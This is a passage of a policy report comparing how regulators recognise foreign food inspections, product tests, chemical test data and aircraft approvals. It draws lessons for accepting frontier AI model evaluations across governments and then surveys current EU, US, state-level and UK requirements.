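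It is debatable whether this was a failure of equivalence. American auditors had approved a system that was letting defective meat through, and the closer checks came only because of a police investigation. But FSIS had kept the power to inspect at the border and to suspend trade, and it used both powers within months. An agreement that relied only on documents, with no checks on arrival, might have left the problem in place for years.

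### Chinese poultry and the US Congress

Congress stopped the US review of China's poultry inspection system before the regulator, FSIS, had decided whether to accept poultry slaughtered in China. China had asked the United States to recognise the system in April 2004. FSIS reviewed China's laws and visited its plants, and in 2006 it allowed China to export cooked poultry made from birds slaughtered in the United States or another approved country.

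In December 2007, Congress prohibited the agriculture department from spending money to establish or implement any rule allowing poultry imports from China, and it renewed the ban in March 2009. Supporters of the ban cited a series of scandals over contaminated Chinese food. The ban prevented FSIS from completing its review or putting into effect the permission it had already given.

China challenged the 2009 provision at the WTO in *US-Poultry (China)* (DS392). The United States argued that the provision concerned an equivalence procedure, so only Article 4 applied, and China had made no claim under that article. The panel disagreed. As Delev and Greaves Siew note, it held that equivalence is also subject to the agreement's general rules, including those on scientific evidence.

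That decided much of the case, because Congress had not based the ban on a risk assessment. In its September 2010 report, the panel found that the United States had breached the rules on science. It also found that the country had caused undue delay and had discriminated arbitrarily against China, since other countries could still go through the normal FSIS process.

The victory gave China little immediate benefit. The budget provision had expired a year earlier, so the panel recommended no change to it. The panel did not decide whether Chinese poultry was safe, and its ruling against the funding ban could not force FSIS to decide in China's favour. FSIS reaffirmed its approval of China's processing system in 2013 but did not admit cooked products from birds slaughtered in China until 2019, 15 years after the original request.

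### Why recognition is rare

Scholars offer several explanations. The trade lawyer Marsha Echols, whom Delev and Greaves Siew quote, blames the "unworkable complexity" of the rules. Delev and Greaves Siew put more weight on the right to refuse that Article 4 in effect gives importing countries. That right helps to explain why the overall number is low, but Article 4 applied to both New Zealand's lamb and American chicken, so other causes must account for their different outcomes.

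One factor is whether the two governments want the same thing. More data helped with shellfish because both sides wanted to keep sewage out of raw oysters and disagreed only about how to check. More data did not resolve the dispute over chicken, because European governments objected to the method as well as the result. A negotiator can find out early whether the goals match by asking what evidence would change the other side's mind. If no laboratory result would, an equivalence review is likely to waste several years.

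Enforcement matters more after recognition than before it. The EU reduced its checks on New Zealand as the trade proved reliable, while Brazil's recognition rested on inspectors who did not do their job. Delev and Greaves Siew suggest that governments could carry out a "trust assessment" of each trading partner alongside the usual risk assessment, which could help officials decide where to focus their effort. But FSIS had assessed Brazil's inspectors shortly before the scandal and been satisfied, so a formal measure of trust could easily have been wrong too.

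Reviews are also expensive, and most of the money is spent before any trade begins. The shellfish review took scientists, lawyers and trade negotiators years, and at first it opened the American market to only two countries. The EU and New Zealand could justify a permanent committee because they traded so much meat and dairy. A poor country with modest exports faces a similar burden of proof with fewer scientists and less to gain. Delev and Greaves Siew recommend technical assistance for such countries, which would reduce their costs but not the importing country's work.

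Domestic politics is the hardest cause to measure. Its role is clear in the Chinese case because Congress wrote the ban into law, but elsewhere it is mixed with genuine concerns about safety. The European ministers who rejected antimicrobial washes were defending a principle of hygiene but also shielding European poultry farmers from American competition. American ranchers' groups had called for a ban on Brazilian beef before the department imposed one, but the rejected shipments were a good reason to act regardless of what the ranchers wanted.

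## Why did some product-testing agreements work and others fail?

Most manufactured goods, including kettles and radios, fall under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), while a separate treaty covers food. The TBT Agreement's duty to accept foreign rules is weaker than the food treaty's, yet governments have reported far more agreements under it. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) reports that WTO members had notified 47 mutual recognition agreements on goods by February 2005. Delev and Greaves Siew found only 11 notifications of food equivalence by January 2024.

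The comparison makes product-testing agreements look better than they are, because most of them require less of the importing country, which accepts a foreign laboratory's test but keeps its own rule. Several still failed, and one treaty between the EU and the United States contains both successes and failures.

### What the WTO asks of importing countries

Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to "give positive consideration" to accepting another member's technical regulation as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that it adequately fulfils the objectives of their own. Under the food rule, an importing country "shall accept" a foreign measure once the exporting country has objectively demonstrated that it works. Article 2.7 lets the importing government decide whether it is satisfied, and even then requires it only to consider the request. A country that requires fireproof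 kettles would have to seriously consider accepting kettles with a cut-off switch instead, but it could probably refuse without breaching the article.

Article 6 deals with tests and certificates and is somewhat stronger. Members must ensure "whenever possible" that they accept the results of foreign conformity assessment, even when the procedures differ from their own, but again only if they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. Governments are expected to consult about the lasting competence of each other's laboratories, and they must take accreditation into account as a sign of competence. An importing country may accept results only from laboratories that the exporting government has designated. The article encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition agreements but doesn't oblige them to conclude any.

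The softer wording may be due to the range of rules the treaty covers. Food safety measures all protect life or health, so a government can in principle state a level of protection. Technical regulations may also aim to protect national security or prevent deceptive labelling, and it is harder to say when two such rules achieve the same result.

### Who vouches for a test report

An official who receives a test report on a foreign kettle has usually never seen the laboratory that did the test, so several institutions exist to give officials reasons to believe such reports.

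The first requirement is a written standard for the test itself. For a kettle, the standard specifies how much water to put in, where to attach the temperature sensor and how long to leave the power on. Without one, two careful laboratories could record different temperatures for the same kettle.

The laboratory must also be able to follow the standard. ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard published in 1999, sets out what a competent testing laboratory needs. Its staff must know the methods, and it must be able to trace the calibration of its instruments to recognised measurement standards and estimate the uncertainty of its results. Before accrediting a laboratory, an accreditation body sends assessors to watch the staff at work. The accreditation covers only named tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure kettle temperatures may not be accredited to measure radio noise.

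A proficiency test checks the results directly. An organiser sends the same item, or identical ones, to several laboratories and compares their answers. A common score is

z = (x - X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers normal. Suppose the accepted temperature of a kettle's base is 180 degrees and σ is 2 degrees. A laboratory that reports 181 degrees scores 0.5, which is fine. One that reports 185 scores 2.5, which by convention is a warning because it lies between 2 and 3. One that reports 187 scores 3.5 and has to find out what went wrong.

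Good scores on a proficiency test can mislead. If the standard told every laboratory to attach the sensor in the wrong place, they could all agree on the wrong temperature. Laboratories also usually know they are being tested and can take more care than they normally would.

Accreditation bodies also need checking. Under an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) set up in 2000, accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another. The evaluators examine a body's procedures and watch its assessors inspect a laboratory. Members then treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable. But the arrangement binds accreditation bodies, not governments, so a regulator can still reject a report from an accredited laboratory.

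Designation fills that gap by having the exporting government name laboratories as competent to test against the importing country's rules and take responsibility for supervising them. This was a problem for the United States, which had no coordinated system for accrediting laboratories. According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, European negotiators doubted that American regulators could guarantee the quality of their laboratories, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology created a programme to oversee them.

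### One treaty with six annexes

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the United States and the European Community (the part of the EU that handled trade) has a general framework and six annexes, each for a different type of product. The two sides finished negotiating the text in 1997, signed it in 1998 and brought it into force on 1 December of that year. Large companies had lobbied for it through the Transatlantic Business Dialogue, a group of more than 100 chief executives.

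| Annex | Lead US agency | Planned transition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 24 months | Went into operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | FCC | 24 months | Went into operation |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | 18 months | Went into operation |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Tied to the telecommunications annexes | Broke down |
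| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 3 years | Never fully operational |
| Inspections of drug factories | FDA | 3 years | Stalled, then revived in 2017 |

Under the framework, European laboratories would test products against American requirements and American laboratories would test against European ones, so neither side had to accept the other's rules. A government that wanted to list a new laboratory sent its proposal to the other side, which normally had 60 days to confirm or oppose it. If the other side objected to the laboratory's competence, it had to provide documented evidence.

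Both sides also kept strong safeguards. If one side challenged a listed laboratory and the joint committees could not agree within about 20 days, the laboratory lost its status at the challenger's request. Regulators could remove a dangerous product from the market immediately, but had to explain why within 15 days. Either side could end a single annex with six months' notice. These safeguards applied to most annexes, so they can't explain why some worked and others did not.

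### Radio equipment and boats

Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device doesn't emit enough radio noise to disturb other equipment and can tolerate the noise around it. A laboratory puts the device in a shielded room, measures its emissions at each frequency and compares them with a limit. The European and American rules differed, and the EU, unlike the FCC, also required most products to be tested for noise tolerance. But a competent laboratory could run both sets of tests with much the same equipment.

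In 1998 the FCC had also begun to let private laboratories certify new telecommunications equipment, which until then only the FCC could do. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that the United States needed at least this reform to join the agreement, because it could hardly accept certificates from private European bodies while refusing them from American ones. After the reform, European certifiers joined a group of private certifiers that the FCC already supervised.

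During the transition, each side had to accept and evaluate the other's test reports and give the applicant an answer within six weeks. Regulators could therefore judge the foreign laboratories by real reports. They could ask for more information only about omissions, inconsistencies or departures from the rules, so they couldn't use these requests to repeat the whole assessment. The 24-month transition ended in December 2000. The US Trade Representative's page on the treaty, *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement*, lists a January 2001 announcement of an agreement to reduce barriers to trade in telecommunications and electronics products.

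The boat annex was even simpler because the United States agreed at the outset that the bodies already certifying boats for the EU met American requirements, so it didn't have to assess foreign laboratories one by one.

### Electrical safety

OSHA, which regulates workplace safety, lets employers use many kinds of electrical equipment only if a laboratory it recognises has approved them. The annex allowed European laboratories to gain this recognition, but OSHA still decided which ones to recognise.

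Under the agreement, a laboratory that met the relevant international guides also met American requirements, but European governments still had to submit a complete assessment of each laboratory under OSHA's own procedures. OSHA would then consent or object, normally within 120 business days, which is nearly six months. Before the telecommunications annexes became operational, it had no deadline. OSHA agreed to rely on European authorities to visit the laboratories, but it promised only to "consider" changes to its regulations.

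The telecommunications annexes relied on the same international guides, so a lack of common laboratory standards can't explain the different result. OSHA would not accept a European government's approval in place of its own, and the electrical safety annex didn't require it to.

American companies had little reason to press OSHA to change its mind. Manufacturers could sell most electrical equipment in the EU by declaring themselves that it met the rules, so American exporters didn't need the annex. The US National Electrical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 450 companies, at first opposed it. Laboratories that OSHA had already recognised also had a protected market. A European Commission official told the researchers that the annex was not "balanced". The official represented one side of the dispute, but an American industry source also said the agreement had little effect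 on companies' daily operations.

The negotiators had tried to put some pressure on OSHA. Under the EU-US agreement, the telecommunications and electromagnetic annexes could not become operational until a "representative number" of laboratories had gained acceptance under the electrical safety annex. In theory, American telecommunications companies would then have wanted OSHA to cooperate. But the other two annexes went ahead, and by May 2002 the EU was preparing to withdraw from the electrical safety annex.

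### Medical devices

In Europe, government-approved private bodies assess most moderate- and high-risk medical devices. In the United States, FDA assesses devices and inspects factories itself. Under the annex, FDA was therefore meant to rely on foreign private companies for work that it had only begun to hand over at home, in a pilot programme.

The two sides limited the risk by starting with less dangerous products. Assessments of the devices themselves covered simple items, such as wheelchairs and surgeons' gloves, and a list of more complex ones, including X-ray machines and ultrasound scanners. The two sides excluded the highest-risk class. The FDA could add products if its domestic pilot succeeded.

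A European body could join the permanent list only after submitting "a sufficient number of adequate reports" during the three-year transition, and it could write those reports only if manufacturers hired it. But until 2002 FDA reviewed applications of this kind without charging a fee, so manufacturers had little reason to pay a private body instead. The programme had little to offer them until its assessors had proved their competence, which the assessors could not do without customers. Even at the end of the process, FDA would keep the final decision on each product.

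FDA's later conduct suggests it did not object to private auditors in principle. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began as a pilot in 2014, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can rely on a single audit of a manufacturer. They jointly assess the private organisations that carry out the audits. FDA accepts the audit reports in place of its own routine inspections. The EU takes part only as an observer.

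### Inspections of drug factories

Medicine regulators inspect factories to check that companies follow good manufacturing practice, such as keeping equipment clean and recording what goes into each batch. Before the agreement, American and European inspectors might both visit the same factory and ask similar questions.

This annex was closer to food equivalence than to ordinary product testing, because each side would judge the other's public inspectorates. The EU-US agreement defined equivalence as systems "sufficiently comparable" for their inspection reports to show whether a factory met the requirements, even if their procedures differed. Each inspectorate needed the legal power to enter factories, take samples and remove bad products from the market. It also needed trained staff, rules against conflicts of interest and a record of consistent performance.

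Once an inspectorate was on the list, the importing side would normally endorse its reports. If a report contained serious inconsistencies, or defects appeared in medicines on sale, the importing side could ask questions, then request another inspection, and finally send its own inspectors.

The three-year transition ended in late 2001 with the annex still not fully in operation. FDA had a lot of work to do, because it had to be satisfied with the medicines authorities in each of the EU's 15 member states, and several states had separate authorities for human and animal medicines.

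The revival began in 2012, when Congress gave FDA explicit authority to rely on inspections by capable foreign governments. Much drug manufacturing had meanwhile moved to Asia, and inspectors checking well-run European factories were unavailable to inspect factories in India or China. From 2014, FDA observed the EU's existing audits, in which inspectors from some European countries examined the inspectorate of another. By early 2017 it had observed more than a dozen. The EU assessed FDA in turn.

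In March 2017 the two sides adopted a new version of the annex. FDA started relying on eight countries' inspectorates that November and added the others as it finished assessing them. It recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019, more than 20 years after the original agreement took effect. The new annex deferred decisions on some difficult products, including human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

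### Is recognition something regulators have to manage?

Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that mutual recognition is always "managed". Signing an agreement starts a relationship in which regulators keep adjusting how much they rely on each other. They can do this in four ways:

- set conditions that the other country must meet before recognition begins
- decide how automatic acceptance will be, for example by accepting test data but not final approvals
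- limit the products that the agreement covers
- keep safeguards for afterwards, such as joint monitoring and a right to withdraw

A government that is unsure about one of these can be stricter on another. It might begin with a few low-risk products and add more as it gains confidence. The researchers distinguish confidence, which rests on knowledge of how the other system works, from trust, which involves accepting more risk.

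The drug annex fits this account well, even though it was revived long after the account was written. FDA began with some countries and some products, expanded the list as it learned more, and kept the right to inspect a factory itself. But careful design isn't enough. The medical device annex had similar features but never got properly started, even though it covered a limited set of products, provided for joint training and let FDA make the final decision.

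The researchers look at three things to explain why some agreements succeed: whether the countries' regulatory systems are compatible, whether domestic institutions are willing to carry out the agreement, and whether international bodies can monitor compliance and settle disputes. The third helps explain why recognition works better inside the EU, where the European Commission and a court can enforce it. It explains less about the differences between the annexes, which shared a joint committee that could not overrule either side.

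Domestic institutions explain more of why some agreements worked and others failed. American trade officials wanted an agreement, but FDA and OSHA were wary of accepting foreign certificates and, in the researchers' account, obstructed the annexes when they thought their safety missions were at risk. Unlike the trade negotiators, those agencies would have had to answer to Congress and the public if a foreign laboratory had missed a dangerous defect. Commercial pressure also mattered. Telecommunications companies wanted recognition, while most American electrical manufacturers did not.

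According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, the European Commission concluded more generally in 2004 that "traditional" agreements, which cover tests but leave the two sides' rules different, had proved unattainable. It preferred agreements based on common or equivalent rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer see cost as a problem, because under a traditional agreement a company may still have to pay for two sets of tests and run two production lines, even if one laboratory does all the testing. But "unattainable" is too strong, because the telecommunications and electromagnetic annexes were traditional agreements and they worked.

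### What separated success from failure

Stable standards let laboratories learn the other side's requirements once and use that knowledge for years. When the EU replaced its telecommunications directive in 1999, during the transition, it let manufacturers declare most equipment compliant themselves. American laboratories lost some potential work, but their skills remained useful because the methods for measuring radio emissions changed much less than the law. In 2004 the EU and the United States went further and agreed to accept each other's approvals of some marine safety equipment, because both sets of rules followed the same international conventions. Newer versions may replace frontier models within months, so a long review of testers could be worthwhile only if the test methods outlast the models.

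Regulators came to trust each other's results more quickly when the property being tested could be measured. If a regulator doubts a report on a device's radio emissions, another laboratory can measure the same device. A factory inspection is harder to repeat, because conditions change and inspectors have to judge which faults matter. Regulators did eventually recognize each other's drug inspections, but it took two decades and they had to watch each other work. Measurability wasn't enough on its own, since recognition of electrical safety tests failed even though laboratories can measure electrical safety about as well as radio noise. Dangerous-capability evaluations resemble both emissions tests and factory inspections, because they produce scores but somebody has to judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit the capability.

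Regulators also needed matching powers. European and American drug inspectorates were both public bodies that could enter factories and get medicines withdrawn, so each could recognize the other's work as similar to its own. For medical devices, a government agency's counterpart was a private company. For electrical equipment, European governments could designate a laboratory, but only OSHA could make that laboratory's approval count in an American workplace. A similar mismatch could arise between an AI institute that tests models by voluntary agreement and a regulator that can order a model off the market.

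The last condition was money for building confidence. Joint inspections and training take experienced staff away from their normal work, and both FDA annexes required them only as far as the authorities' resources allowed. A regulator is more likely to find the resources if recognition later saves it work. FDA could expect to make fewer trips to European drug factories. But OSHA didn't test electrical products itself, so admitting European laboratories would have given it more laboratories to supervise without saving it any testing.

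## Can regulators share test data and still decide for themselves?

Chemical regulators have shared test data while making their own decisions since 1981. When a laboratory in one participating country tests a pesticide by an agreed method, the other countries must accept the study, but each decides for itself whether to allow the pesticide. Aviation regulators share more than data. Under agreements between governments, they also accept much of the judgement behind a foreign approval, and flying became very safe while they did so. But in October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

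### One test for many governments

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, runs the chemicals arrangement, which is called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The duty to accept data is legally binding, according to OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*. It covers laboratory and environmental studies of pesticides, industrial chemicals, medicines, cosmetics and food additives, but not trials on people.

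To qualify, a study must follow one of more than 160 OECD test guidelines, each of which describes how to carry out a particular test, for example on skin irritation or on how a chemical behaves in water. The laboratory must also follow the principles of good laboratory practice, which govern how it plans, supervises and records its work. It must archive its raw data so that an inspector can audit a study long after it ended. OECD (2015) traces these principles to the 1970s, when some governments discovered that laboratories had sent them fraudulent studies.

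Each country's inspectors visit its laboratories and audit randomly chosen studies. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries watch them carry out a full inspection. A Canadian regulator can therefore use a study from a Korean laboratory it does not know, because it trusts the Korean inspectors and knows that foreign inspectors have evaluated them. If a country's inspectors have not passed this evaluation, other countries do not have to accept its data. This arrangement binds governments, unlike the accreditation arrangement for product-testing laboratories.

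A government that receives a qualifying study can't ask the company to repeat it. But it can ask for further tests if it needs more information or if the results conflict, and it can interpret the study as it likes. Suppose a pesticide causes no harm in rats at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. One government divides that dose by 100 to set a safe limit for people, which gives 0.1 milligrams. Another divides by 300, which gives about 0.03. If people are likely to consume 0.05 milligrams, the first government can approve the pesticide and the second can ban it.

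### What the system saves

A company spends about €21.5 million on health and environmental tests for one new pesticide ingredient, according to OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the OECD's chemical safety programme saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, after costs of about €8 million. Nearly all of the savings come from tests that companies don't have to repeat, and about two-thirds come from pesticides. The programme also spares more than 32,000 laboratory animals a year.

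For this estimate, the OECD assumed that without the programme, a second country would reject 35% of the data on a new pesticide and 30% of the data on an industrial chemical. It based these figures on surveys of the industries concerned, which benefit from the system and may have overstated the problem. But even if the true shares were half as large, the savings would still be about 19 times the cost. The estimate also leaves out medicines and the value of getting products to market sooner.

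### How a country joins

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. A newcomer starts as a provisional member, and must accept qualifying data from the full participants even though they don't have to accept data from its laboratories. Meanwhile, it sets up its own inspection programme, sends staff to training courses and observes evaluations in other countries. When it is ready, a team of three experts evaluates its inspectors on site. The OECD says it can invite the newcomer to become a full participant if the team's report satisfies the other countries.

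Seven countries have completed the process: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China, a large chemicals producer, is not among them. Recognition can be limited to certain products. In 2021, Argentina's recognition covered industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), but not medicines.

The provisional stage could suit countries that have no AI institute. They could begin by using other countries' evaluation data and offer their own once other institutes had watched them work.

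### How a new test gets in

Agreeing on the tests is the slow part of the system. A scientist who invents a new method must first show that it measures something relevant to health or the environment and that it gives consistent results. Other laboratories then try it on samples without knowing which chemical is which. This stage can cost several hundred thousand euros, and the OECD describes it as the most demanding part of the process.

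A government's national coordinator can then propose the method to the OECD. The coordinators from all the countries normally meet each April and decide whether to take on the project. If they accept it, a lead country and a group of experts draft the guideline, check the evidence and revise the text after comments, and the coordinators then have to approve it. The OECD stage typically takes 18 months to three years, on top of the time spent on validation. ICAPO (2026), which represents animal protection groups in this work, puts it at one to three years. Its members and the United States have just started a project on a test for respiratory irritation that uses reconstructed human tissue instead of animals.

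Three years could be too slow for tests of frontier models. But the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice apply to any test, including kinds invented later. AI institutes could first agree on how to record and audit an evaluation, and leave the choice of tasks open. Chemical regulators may also use studies that don't follow a guideline if they consider them sound, but they don't have to.

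The OECD expects the formulas and software behind a published guideline to be available to the public. AI institutes could not easily follow this rule, because they need to keep some test content secret.

### What regulators delegated on the 737 MAX

An aircraft maker needs its home authority, which for Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to approve each new design. Foreign authorities then validate the approval, normally re-examining only part of the design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did this under an agreement with the United States that took effect in 2011. Boeing applied to both authorities for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012, and both granted it in March 2017.

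The crashes involved flight control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, so a false reading could make the software push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), by a panel from two US agencies and nine foreign authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. MCAS had become much more aggressive during development, but the safety assessments had not been updated to match. Too few FAA specialists worked on the project, and some had little experience of the technology. The panel also heard that Boeing employees acting for the FAA faced undue pressure.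 One of them raised concerns about MCAS within Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA, according to a congressional report described by Business Jet Traveler.

Both authorities also treated the aircraft as a new version of an older one, so Boeing didn't have to reassess parts of the design that its changes didn't affect. The panel found that Boeing had followed the rule, but that the rule didn't adequately address how many changes interact. Frontier developers make a similar comparison when they judge a new model by how little it differs from an earlier one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5.

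EASA concentrated on the new features it knew were important, such as the engines and the cockpit displays. In its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency complains that it had no adequate warning that MCAS was new or critical. So Boeing's view of what mattered influenced the FAA's review and, through it, EASA's.

But poor information doesn't explain everything. During its first review, EASA had also chosen to look at the aircraft's wiring and at how pilots would handle unreliable airspeed readings. It later found serious problems in both areas.

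### Separate decisions to ground the aircraft

After the first crash, in Indonesia, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day, relying on the FAA's judgement a second time.

The second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The preliminary investigation found that the crew had carried out the emergency checklist for this type of fault before losing control.

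Other authorities then stopped waiting for the FAA. China told its airlines to ground the 737 MAX on 11 March, while the FAA announced only that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS. EASA suspended all 737 MAX flights in Europe on 12 March, including those by foreign airlines. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft that day, either at about the same time or later.

Foreign authorities accepted the FAA's approval but kept the power to withdraw their own. That power limited the damage, as it did when American officials suspended imports of Brazilian beef. But in both cases the authorities used it only after something had gone badly wrong.

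### What Europe checked for itself

EASA decided not to let the 737 MAX return to service on the FAA's assurance alone. Its conditions, listed in AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*, included approving Boeing's design changes itself and completing an independent review of the wider design. EASA's pilots flew the aircraft and tested failures in simulators, and its engineers audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer.

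The review found problems beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could also have moved the tail and forced the nose down, so Boeing had to separate the wires. In the simulator, some failures had different effects from those recorded in Boeing's documents. Boeing had not properly tested how sensor faults would affect certain high-precision approaches. EASA ran its own tests, was not satisfied with the results and prohibited those approaches in Europe.

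EASA let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. Even in its own review, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure, because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

These findings show that a second regulator can discover a lot by investigating for itself, but they don't prove that EASA would have caught the MCAS problem with a fuller review in 2017. By 2019, EASA knew how two aircraft had crashed, and it had far more staff working on the review than a normal validation would justify.

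### Is it safer to accept data than decisions?

When regulators share test data, each can still make its own judgement. But a government that accepts another's decision also accepts any mistake in the reasoning behind it. The more countries rely on the same authority, the further its mistakes can spread. In aviation, for example, AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* refers to the "long-established primacy" of the FAA among regulators.

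The contrast is less sharp in practice. EASA carried out a partial review and issued its own approval rather than just copying the FAA's decision. Shared data can also spread errors. A second regulator may miss a laboratory's mistake, and no regulator can find a hazard in a study that didn't test for it. Even if Boeing had sent EASA every safety document on MCAS, the agency would still have had to realise that they were out of date.

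Defenders of reliance can cite its safety record. In the five years before the panel's report, the world had only one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and the panel credited much of this to the FAA's certification process. Most aviation authorities delegate some work to industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority supervises it properly.

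Full duplication would also take a lot of expert time. EASA (2020) reports that its review occupied about 20 experts for about 20 months. If they worked full-time, that is roughly 33 person-years, mostly on the flight controls of a single aircraft family. Five authorities doing the same would need more than 160 person-years, and many countries don't have the experts.

By contrast, a government needs only about two person-years to assess the data on a new pesticide. At the €45 an hour that the OECD uses for government staff, and 1,700 working hours a year, this costs about €150,000, less than 1% of what the company spends on the tests. Chemical regulators can therefore share the results of expensive tests and still afford to assess them separately. Aviation regulators find it harder to divide the work this way, because much of the effort goes into understanding how a complex design could fail.

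EASA still relies on the FAA. Its head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in American projects, and that EASA would now take a more independent role, as AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports. A regulator can be more independent without repeating all of its counterpart's work, as long as it chooses for itself which parts to examine.

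An AI institute with limited staff could do the same with a foreign evaluation. If it received only the conclusion that a model was safe, it would have little to check. With the transcripts and test settings, it might notice that the evaluators gave up on a difficult task after a few attempts, and spend its own time on that task.

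## What do governments require of frontier model evaluations today?

The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, while the United States and the United Kingdom rely mainly on voluntary testing. In all three, developers do most of the testing and can release a model without government approval of their dangerous-capability results. A country that wanted to accept foreign evaluations would therefore find many test results but few official safety decisions.

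| Jurisdiction | What developers must do | Who tests | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | The developer, often with an outside evaluator; the AI Office can also test | Fines, or restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| US federal government | No general legal duty to test | The developer, and CAISI by agreement | No automatic consequence |
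| California and New York | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | The developer | Fines for breaking the rules |
| UK | No general legal duty to test | The developer, and AISI by agreement | The developer decides |
| China | Complete a security assessment and register certain public services | The provider or an outside assessor; officials can also test | Officials can refuse registration |

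### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also designate models below that threshold.

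*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four duties that the EU AI Act places on developers. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents, and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation methods, including adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or what score is too high.

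A voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail. According to CSIS, companies that sign it agree to use outside evaluators unless they can't find adequate experts or the model has a "safe equivalent", meaning that it resembles an existing model that is safe enough. As with the approval of the 737 MAX, comparing a product with an older version avoids unnecessary work but relies heavily on the developer's view of which changes matter.

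Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But developers don't need its approval to release a model. If the AI Office takes no action against a model, that isn't a finding that the model is safe, so another country would have no European decision to accept.

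### Voluntary testing and private auditors in the United States

The White House considered a stricter approach in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a process in which companies would release such models only after proving them safe. The executive order that President Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary framework that lets companies give the government access to their models before release.

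CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test their models before release, but no law makes a release depend on the results. However, on 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A foreign government could therefore accept a favourable CAISI evaluation and still find that its citizens couldn't use the model.

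In September 2026 the White House turned to private auditors through an accord on internal controls and independent audits, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, gives the dates that the companies later accepted. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

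A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards for the controls. Each company also sets its own standards, so auditors may check six companies against six different sets. The accord sets no deadline for the audits. The FDA was wary of relying on private European bodies to assess medical devices, and a European government might be just as wary of an auditor that an American developer chose and paid.

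### State laws

Binding laws in California and New York mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

Neither law requires an outside evaluation. Legislators removed that requirement from drafts of both bills, so developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026. CSIS concludes that governments agree much more on publishing safety frameworks than on who should check the models.

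The state laws also cover fewer models than the EU's. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the state threshold in May 2026 and about 15 between the two thresholds. The EU's heaviest duties would therefore cover about 18 models, while the two state laws would cover only three.

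The real numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. The gap between the thresholds still matters for recognition, because the EU would require an evaluation for a model that falls between them, but California might have no evaluation for the EU to accept.

### The United Kingdom and China

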